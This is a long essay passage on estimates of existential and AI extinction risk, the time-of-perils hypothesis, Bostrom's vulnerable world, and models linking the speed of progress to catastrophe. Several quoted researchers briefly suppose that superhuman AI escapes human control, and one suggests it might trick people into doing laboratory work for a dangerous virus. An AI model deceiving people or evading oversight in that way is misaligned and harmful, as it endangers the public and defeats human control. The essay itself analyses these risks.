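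The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, and its recent questions are narrower. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports their answers as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The chance of extinction should be lower, because many disasters on that scale would leave survivors.

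The institute has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models. Harford reports that these forecasts give an AI disaster of roughly the same scale a chance of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and a disaster from any cause an 8.5% chance by 2050. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the models now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill fades on unusual ones, such as human extinction.

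The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a more alarming result. A panel of 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or very severe damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so we can learn almost nothing about the chance of extinction from this result.

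### What people inside the industry say

In September 2026 several people who had helped build modern AI gave much higher figures for much shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was worried about future systems far more capable than people, which might emerge once AI begins to improve itself, rather than about present chatbots. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes both men.

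Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Both spoke in interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gives no number. He had long expected a fairly gradual and manageable transition, but now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

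Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates that are even further apart. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of AI doom at 99.99%, whereas Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios also notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

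Estimates often change meaning when other people repeat them. Axios describes the 10% to 25% given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute cites his 25% as a chance of human extinction. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moves the deadline for Hubinger's estimate, which covers the decade to 2036. Hubinger's former colleague Jacob Coxon was the one who wrote of the end of the decade, and he gave no percentage. Spread evenly, a 10% risk is about 1.05% a year over ten years, but about 2.6% a year over four.

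### Do such numbers carry any information?

The most thorough criticism of these estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026). They argue that readers would ask for evidence if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, and that people should ask the same of anyone who estimates the existential risk from AI. A forecaster could try to justify an estimate with past cases, a theory that implies it, or personal judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is good enough for AI policy. They accept that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids, which depends on a purely physical system.

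Past cases help us estimate a new risk only if they resemble it. An insurer can predict a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, but nobody has a record of planets that built superhuman machines. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looked for the closest substitutes, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. The starting estimate for human extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines these cases. Narayanan and Kapoor would conclude that the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison.

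*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen et al., 2026) derives rough probabilities that AI will destroy humanity by listing four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, it might have no goals that lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable systems that do. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the risk is about 66%. The calculation shows how the answer depends on these beliefs and lets people find the step on which they disagree, but it doesn't establish whether 50% or 90% is right.

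That leaves personal judgment, and sceptics doubt that working on AI improves it enough to make the estimates reliable. A *Washington Post* editorial quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* argues that insiders have no "special knowledge" of what machines that don't yet exist will become. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, thinks the forecasts are better understood as "prophecies", because each relies on assumptions nobody can test. It adds that Vermeer and his colleagues examined extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and concluded that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles, though they couldn't rule it out.

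The objection about special knowledge is partly right. People at AI companies see new models before anyone else, so they may well know more about how fast the technology is advancing. But whether a superhuman system could kill everyone also depends on biology, infrastructure and how governments would react. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in computer science and microbiology, told Scripps News that making a dangerous virus requires many delicate steps and would more likely fail than succeed. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told the same outlet that a much smarter system might trick people into doing the laboratory work. Nobody has yet observed such a system, so neither a microbiologist nor an AI engineer can settle the matter from experience.

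Narayanan and Kapoor don't conclude that the risk is zero. Their main concern is legitimacy, because a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to give them reasons, and an unexplained 10% is not a reason. This is a good objection to treating the figure as a measurement, but a weaker one to using a range of figures to see what would follow from each. Governments also have to make decisions about AI without reliable numbers, and allowing a dangerous-looking technology depends on a judgment about its danger just as much as restricting it does.

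### Why informed people give such different answers

Part of the gap comes from who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the discussion, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. People who attend such an event are more likely to be worried already. The organisation behind the interviews with Irving and Nanda acknowledges a similar bias. It found interviewees through personal contacts, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

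Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its latest survey responded. If worried people were more likely to respond, the survey's estimates of the risk are too high. AI Impacts also thinks the survey probably underrepresented staff at the top AI companies, because it invited people who publish at leading conferences and those staff now publish less. This would make the estimates too low if those staff are more worried than other researchers.

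People also start from different places. Some start from history, in which no technology has ever wiped out humanity, and want strong evidence before moving far from a very low figure. Others start from the argument that people may lose control of machines much more capable than themselves, and may need strong evidence to become less worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Their estimates may therefore be low because they haven't heard the arguments, though the people who know the arguments best may have studied them because they already found them convincing.

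Discussion may not remove such differences, even between reasonable people. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI will cause extinction at 1% and another puts it at 30%, and both learn something they agree is twice as likely if it will as if it won't. By Bayes's rule, the first should move to about 2% and the second to about 46%. They have responded to the evidence in the same way, yet they are further apart in percentage points than before. It would take far stronger evidence to bring their estimates close together, and the tournament's participants had little of it to offer one another.

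Some disagreement about the size of existential risk is about values. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that influential definitions of existential risk count a failure to reach the highest possible level of technology as a catastrophe. This implies that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be a disaster comparable to extinction, which few people would accept. Two forecasters could agree about what is likely to happen but still give different figures for existential risk, because they disagree about which futures count as ruined. Estimates of the chance of extinction alone mostly avoid this problem.

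### A range to work with

The tournament's 1% and 6% are the best starting points for the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, because they are group medians for a clearly defined event. The lower figure should probably be somewhat higher, because AI has progressed faster than expected. Existential catastrophe is a broader category, so its probability must be at least as high. Ord estimates it at 17%, and the averages in the AI Impacts surveys are close to that, although they concern AI alone and have no deadline. A range of 1% to 20% for this century is therefore reasonable, though it is not the margin of error of a measurement. Irving's and Yampolskiy's estimates are well above this range, and some sceptics would go below it.

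Estimates for the next ten years are even less settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%, while Hubinger puts the chance that it kills everyone by 2036 at more than 10%. Averaging the two figures would only hide the disagreement.

Even the bottom of the range, 1% a century, is almost ninety times the tightest upper limit on the risk of natural extinction. Unless it later falls, a risk that high rules out lasting survival, so even someone who trusts the superforecasters more than the insiders has no grounds for calling humanity's survival secure. The choice between 1% and 20% matters more for judging past decisions, because a benefit that justifies a 1% risk may not justify a 20% risk.

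## Whether the danger is temporary

A risk of 1% a century rules out lasting survival only if it never falls. Many people who think the present century is dangerous are hopeful about the long run because they expect the risk to fall later. Their view, called the *time-of-perils hypothesis* after Sagan's phrase, is that existential risk is high now, will fall sharply if humanity survives long enough, and will then stay low.

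The estimates in the previous section are relevant only to the first claim. The other two depend on when the risk falls and by how much. At a risk of one in six a century, humanity has a 69% chance of surviving two centuries, but only about a one in 9,000 chance of surviving fifty. Even a fall to a steady 1% a century would not be enough for lasting survival.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) points out that the claim that the risk is high now is hard to reconcile with the claim that it will later fall. People who think the risk is high now mostly blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain what will change.

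### Growing wiser and spreading out

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Ord treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which might acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individual people stay much the same. Thorstad replies that neither writer gives much reason to expect this or explains how much safer it would make us.

A country with 5% of the world's people would suffer about 5% of the deaths in a human extinction, so a government that cared only about its own citizens would have twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it governed a united world. Thorstad thinks this increase is far too small to produce the fall in risk that the hypothesis needs. But the calculation covers only a government's motive for preventing extinction. Uniting the world would also remove the rivalry between states, which causes much of the danger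 of nuclear war.

Some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, which could make government more patient, but Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are. Another hope is that richer societies will buy more safety. That depends on how economic growth affects risk, which the next section examines.

Settling other planets would protect humanity only against disasters that strike each planet independently, such as asteroid impacts, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risk at about one in 10,000 a century, so removing it would barely change his total estimate of one in six. Thorstad questions whether a few colonists on Mars could defeat a machine that had taken control of the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be better protected, since nothing could reach them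 quickly, but they probably won't exist for millennia. Space settlement may therefore give us good reason to expect low risk in the very distant future, but little reason to expect the risk to fall soon.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one so far, and Bostrom puts this down to luck.

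Bostrom's main example starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

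Szilard could hardly have kept these "easy nukes" secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, some of the dismissed researchers would have worked out the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Eventually extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments confiscate glass and batteries and keep everyone under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic one, society collapses until nobody can build the bombs any more.

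The *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalises from this case. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world with three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
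- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which such a world could be vulnerable.

| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Example | What might prevent it |
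|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first escapes retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | A climate so sensitive that emissions warm the world by 15 to 20°C | Global governance |
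| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even people who cooperate well decide to use it | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution from everyone who could use it |

Scientists have missed hidden dangers before. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in that calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

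Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such events, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were fairly low. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

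The urn model gives a reason to doubt that the danger will pass by itself. Each new invention is a draw from the urn and carries a transition risk, so a civilisation that keeps inventing keeps taking that risk. Once someone has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys civilisation, the world also faces a state risk, which lasts until people find a defence. The hypothesis still allows for a time of perils, a temporary period of high risk, because people might change the conditions that make the world vulnerable.

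### What would make a vulnerable world safe

Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers *differential technological development*, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. For instance, researchers could work on air filters and disease outbreak monitoring rather than laser methods that might make bomb-grade uranium easier to produce.

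Protective inventions may work well against some threats. Better vaccines, masks and ventilation would all help against an engineered disease, whoever released it. But a defence against one weapon is often useless against another, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that where deterrence fails, people would have to defend against each offensive technology. Some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones, may have no adequate defence. Protective inventions can also be dangerous. Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids because the same methods could direct one towards the Earth, and natural impacts are so rare that misuse may be the greater risk.

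Changing people's motives would not help much against a technology that made mass destruction easy. If one person in a million would use it, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might reduce the danger by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether the next such technology would let one person kill a million people or a billion, and in most cases half as many attackers would still be far too many.

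That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what really effective policing might involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Global governance would have to be strong enough to make every state dismantle its nuclear weapons, or to impose surveillance on a country whose constitution protects privacy. A world institution or one dominant superpower could do this.

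Bostrom argues that governments that wait until a black ball appears before taking such powers might act too late, because they might have only hours or days of warning and the system would take years to build. He adds that during the Cold War both superpowers disarmed only to a limited extent, even though they accepted that nuclear war was a real danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by getting rid of most of their weapons.

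### The danger of such powers

The obvious objection is that constant surveillance would take away much of what makes life worth protecting. People who know that everything they do is recorded may stop saying anything unusual, and a majority could use the system to hunt down those who live differently. Dictators could use it to prevent rebellion. Even a system kept on standby would be what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever next came to power.

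A bad world government could be permanent. People have often escaped from bad governments or learned from better ones abroad, but under a world government there would be no other country to flee to or learn from. A permanent global tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, whereas the death of 15% of humanity need not be. Someone concerned mainly with existential risk could therefore accept the vulnerable world hypothesis and still reject world government as the remedy.

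Whether a world government is worth the risk of tyranny depends partly on how long the danger of extinction would otherwise last. For example, a world government could eliminate a 10% risk of extinction per century but have a 30% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Without it, the chance of extinction would reach 27% after three centuries and 34% after four. If extinction and tyranny are equally bad, the government is the better choice only if the danger would otherwise last more than three centuries. People who expect the danger to pass anyway have much less reason to risk tyranny.

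Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and gives no overall verdict. He also admits that better control at home might make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments' power to tax and conscript their citizens. He suggests that a surveillance system could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone saw a recording, and that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes AI monitors whose memories are wiped. Such safeguards might reduce abuse, but a government strong enough to enforce them everywhere would probably also be strong enough to remove them. Narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and closer supervision of companies that make DNA to order, carry much less risk of abuse, though they protect against fewer threats.

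### Could AI end the danger?

Risk might also fall if advanced AI that reliably does what people intend managed the other dangers for them. Thorstad leaves this explanation to a footnote, saying it raises too many questions for a single paper. A commenter called Larks, responding to Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, objects that this is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils, so a case against the hypothesis that omits it is seriously incomplete.

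David Bernard's report for the research group Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that the AI version of the argument may need. Some concern ethics or the quality of future lives. Five concern whether aligned AI would bring lasting safety:

1. It is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
2. It also stops anyone from deploying dangerous AI later.
3. It stays aligned indefinitely.
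4. No malicious person or group ever controls it.
5. There are no unknown dangers that it fails to foresee.

If each of these five premises has a 75% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 24%. At 90% each it is 59%, and at 50% each it is 3%. These figures are only illustrations, and some of the premises may not be strictly necessary. Rethink Priorities quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach such a robust state.

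AI might achieve this safety through the same powers that make people fear Bostrom's remedy. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI could make one country or coalition so strong that it became a world government in practice, and could help that government's constitution last for an extremely long time. The risk would stay low if the constitution were good, but AI would have made the catastrophe permanent if it were bad.

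Wei Dai, another commenter under Harris's summary, gives a reason to expect low risk that doesn't depend on a single good ruler. Eventually people may have invented nearly everything worth inventing, leaving the urn nearly empty. They would then know all the dangers and could build defences without worrying about the next surprise. The risk could stay at 10% a century only if some threat had no defence, or one so expensive that nobody would pay for it. Dai puts the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%. This is a good argument against expecting high risk for ever, but it doesn't show when the risk would fall, and humanity would be very unlikely to survive fifty centuries at 10% a century.

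### Why lasting danger lowers the stakes

It seems natural to think that the more dangerous the world is, the more important it must be to reduce the danger. Thorstad argues that if the danger is permanent, this is wrong. The simplest version of the argument, which builds on work by Ord, gives every century of human life the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. Each future century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

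v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the terms are 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, which add up to four centuries' worth of value. At 1% the future is worth 99 centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

If people could remove all the risk from the present century but none from later ones, the value of the future would rise from four centuries to five at a risk of 20% a century, and from 99 to 100 at 1%. The gain is one century in both cases, because people in the more dangerous world avoid a larger chance of losing a smaller future. Reducing the present century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth more in the safer world, where it adds a whole century, than in the more dangerous one, where it adds a twentieth of a century.

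Even lasting improvements have limited value if the risk remains high. Halving a 20% risk in every century from now on would raise the value of the future from four times that of the present century to nine times. Assuming that later centuries are better than this one does not help much. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times the first, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is still worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century.

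A time of perils changes the result only if it is short and humanity is very safe afterwards. The table shows the value of the same cut in risk, from 20% to 18%, in Thorstad's model, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
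| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of one weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive, should do a great deal to survive it. If they face the same danger every day for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

### What a small chance of safety is worth

The model can mislead people who are unsure whether the danger will last, because the possible futures differ so much in length. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes this point in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to a related paper by Thorstad. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries. The first possibility is worth 4 centuries and the second about 6,400. The weighted average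 is about 640 centuries, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely possibility.

Thorstad has conceded that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils would make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. That result depends mostly on how large the future is assumed to be. With the figures above, that chance would add less than a hundredth of a century, while Bentham's Bulldog gets far larger results by allowing for as many as 10^52 future people. Rethink Priorities warns that relying on tiny chances of enormous value may be fanatical. A 10% chance isn't tiny, however, so the reply is much stronger if there are good reasons to think lasting safety is at least that likely.

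Commenters on an earlier version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, disagreed about what pattern of risk to assume. One argued that a risk that has recently jumped could plausibly fall back, and that few known dangers stay as high as one in four for long. Another replied that if we ignore technological change, we could just as well assume a rising trend or a slow swing, either of which would keep the risk high, but thought ignoring it was a mistake because technology drives the risk. Without looking at particular technologies, no pattern is obviously the right one to assume. Wisdom, settlement and protective technology are too limited to give much support for optimism about the next few centuries. But AI might make us safe, or we might eventually run out of new inventions, and these possibilities are serious enough that a 10% chance of lasting safety seems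 reasonable, and perhaps cautious.

### What past choices put at risk

If a past decision added a one-off 1% chance of extinction this century, the expected loss depends on how long the danger lasts. If the risk is 20% a century for ever, humanity can expect about five more centuries if it survives this one, so the decision removed an expected five years of human history. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, humanity can expect about 8,000 more centuries, and the same decision removed 80 of them in expectation. These calculations give future people's lives the same weight as present ones, which not everyone accepts. On that assumption, a reckless decision was far worse if humanity had a good chance of reaching safety.

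If the risk is permanently 20% a century, humanity has less future to lose, but this makes a past decision less harmful only if someone else would have developed the same technology and created the same risk anyway. If the decision itself raised the risk from Ord's natural level of one in 10,000 a century to a permanent 20%, it reduced the expected future from 9,999 centuries to four.

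## Whether faster progress brings the end closer

Many of the decisions that led to modern technology may have affected only the timing of dangers that would have arrived anyway. If another physicist would soon have made the same discovery, the person who made it first brought its benefits and dangers forward by a few years. To judge such a decision, we need to know what humanity gains or loses by reaching each later stage of its history sooner, perhaps including its end.

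### Skipping a year

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research institute Forethought, Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts science, technology, the economy, culture and moral norms all a year ahead of where they would otherwise be. The usual argument for such a burst is that life keeps improving, so being a year ahead would make people in every later year better off. Ord thinks this argument leaves out how humanity ends.

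An end to humanity is *exogenous* if progress does not change when it happens, as with the sun burning out or an asteroid strike. It is *endogenous* if faster progress brings it sooner. The simplest endogenous example is an invention that kills everyone soon after somebody makes it, but Ord also lists running out of resources and the slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence.

To see the difference, suppose humanity has five years left, in which life would be worth 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, or 60 in total. Now move all progress forward by a year. If the end is exogenous, people still get five years, now worth 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. The total rises to 65 because they swap a year worth 10 for one worth 15. If the end is endogenous, it also comes a year sooner, so they get only the years worth 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the total falls to 50. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track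 on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

The same holds for a future of any length. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, gives approximate formulas for the change in total value when progress moves forward by a short time:

- exogenous end: (value of a final year − value of a present year) × years advanced
- endogenous end: −(value of a present year) × years advanced

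Humanity loses a present year in both cases, but gains a final year only if the end is exogenous. Advancing progress is therefore worthwhile on average if the chance of an exogenous end, multiplied by the value of a final year, is greater than the value of a present year. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance of an exogenous end is enough to break even. Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. But if the value of life levels off at twice its present level, the chance must be at least 50%.

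A reply to Ord, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, argues that we should bet on an exogenous end. A civilisation that lasts until something outside its control destroys it has probably spread widely and governed itself well, so such futures contain most of the value in all possible futures. The reply also gives a counter-case, in which an endogenous end is 15 times as likely and futures with an exogenous end are only 10 times as valuable. By Ord's formulas, if the chance of an exogenous end is 1 in 16, advancing progress is worthwhile only if final years are more than 16 times as good as present ones. Another weakness of the argument for betting on an exogenous end is that part of the value of those futures comes from their length, but advancing progress by a year gains only one final year, however long humanity lasts.

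Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely, and he does not conclude that progress is bad. He compares reaching each stage sooner with reaching it later, which he notes leaves open whether progress is better than stasis. His formulas don't cover a society that never moves beyond its present level, which might last for a longer or a shorter time. The formulas also assume that present years are good on balance. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in human life might be glad to skip one of those years.

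Ord claims that the historical evidence cannot settle the matter. Historians can show that progress has made lives longer, freer and richer, but not whether it has also brought humanity's end closer. He thinks economists have mostly missed the problem because their models often let progress continue forever or give less weight to people who live later.

A permanent increase in the pace of progress has larger effects than a single burst. If everything happens 1% faster, humanity goes through a thousand years' worth of history in about 990 years. If the end comes at a set stage of progress rather than on a set date, people lose about ten years of life of average quality, and the loss grows with the length of the future.

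### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. It rises when people learn how to engineer a pathogen and falls when they learn how to make a vaccine quickly. Technology passes through every level once, and they ask how the speed of progress affects cumulative risk.

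We can add up the hazard year by year, as in the earlier sections, or level by level:

cumulative risk = the sum, over all levels of technology, of (hazard at that level × time spent there).

Cumulative risk is the integral of the hazard rate δ over time, ∫ δ(A) dt, where *A* is the level of technology. Changing variables from time *t* to technology *A* turns this into ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA, which has the speed of progress, dA/dt, in the denominator. Doubling that speed halves the time spent at each level and so halves cumulative risk, provided that cumulative risk was finite to begin with.

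For example, suppose humanity must pass through a century of dangerous technology, with a hazard of 0.2% a year, before it reaches technology that makes it safe. Cumulative risk is 0.2, so the chance of getting through is 82%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years, cumulative risk is 0.1, and the chance is 90%. If progress stops partway, the hazard stays at 0.2% a year forever, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

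Faster progress may still look like a mistake to people living through it, because it raises the risk in the short run if the next levels of technology are more dangerous than the present one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that concern for the near future can be a reason to slow technology down, even though concern for the distant future is a reason to speed it up. The progress also has to last, because a boom that brings the world to a more dangerous level of technology and then collapses adds risk without getting anyone past the danger.

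The result is less reassuring if humanity never reaches safety, because catastrophe is then certain at any speed. Faster progress cannot make it more likely, but can make it happen sooner. Humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years if it stops at a hazard of 0.1% a year, but only about 100 if it moves on quickly to a permanent 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten humanity's life expectancy in this way, but they measure success by the chance of never suffering a catastrophe, which is zero in both cases.

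### Why the two results differ

The disagreement is partly about where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model includes only state risk, the danger of having a technology. The fatal invention in Ord's example is a transition risk, the danger of introducing one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model transition risk, and they allow that taking several risky steps at once may be more dangerous than taking them separately.

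The table reuses the example of the dangerous century. In every row the chance of survival at normal speed is 82%, and only the source of the danger changes. The last row shows the case where doubling the speed of progress makes each year four times as dangerous, perhaps because people have less time to test what they build.

| Source of the danger | Normal speed | Twice as fast | Stop for ever halfway |
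|---|---|---|---|
| Having the technology | 82% | 90% | 0% |
| Each new step, at any speed | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| Each new step, and more so in haste | 82% | 67% | 90% |

In the middle row, speed has no effect on the chance of survival, but it still matters by Ord's measure. In the 18% of cases in which a new step destroys humanity, faster progress makes it happen sooner, and people lose the years they would otherwise have had. Someone could accept both results, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether humanity survives, whereas Ord adds up the value of the years it exists.

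Ord acknowledges that his result can reverse. If advancing progress by a year also skips a year's worth of risk, as it does with state risk, the advance may be good even though it brings all later dangers forward.

The real world has both kinds of risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore look for the rate of technological growth that minimises overall risk, and find that it is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, quotes the explanation that growth can be too fast if haste makes new steps more dangerous, but that the safest rate is still positive as long as there is any state risk.

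To extend the example, suppose state risk adds up to 0.2 at normal speed and the risk from haste adds up to 0.05. Doubling the speed halves the first figure and doubles the second, so each becomes 0.1 and the total falls from 0.25 to 0.2. Doubling the speed again brings the total back up to 0.25, so the safest speed is twice the normal one. If state risk is instead 0.05 and the risk from haste is 0.2, the safest speed is half the normal one.

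A positive safest growth rate may be higher or lower than the present rate, so it doesn't justify the commentary's conclusion that people should outrun risk rather than wait for it to pass. Below the safest rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. But nobody has measured the relative sizes of state risk and transition risk, so we can't use the model to determine whether the world is growing faster or slower than the safest rate.

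### Why richer people might buy more safety

So far the argument only assumes that the hazard will eventually fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest it might fall because of a *wealth effect*, in which people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. In *Securing posterity*, a popular article in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner explains that for centuries people were escaping from poverty and put consumption first. Now that they are richer, they value their lives more and are slowly spending more to protect them.

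This depends on the assumption that extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. With the figures in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, a society that consumes twice the amount at which life is barely worth living would lose 13% of its wellbeing by giving up a tenth of its consumption. A society that consumes eight times that amount would lose only 3%. So the richer society should make the sacrifice to avoid a 3% chance of losing everything, but the poorer one should make it only if the chance is at least 13%.

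In the full model, technology sets how much people could consume, and a planner decides what share they do consume. The rest goes to safety, through spending or bans on risky products. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the share consumed, and α and β measure how strongly each affects the hazard. The main example sets α to 1 and β to 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same share, the hazard doubles. If they keep the amount they consume constant and devote the entire gain to safety, the hazard halves.

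A poor society spends nothing on safety at first, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts to cut the share of output they consume in order to spend more on safety, and the hazard begins to fall. Consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than it could. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, a similar rise and fall that economists have proposed for pollution.

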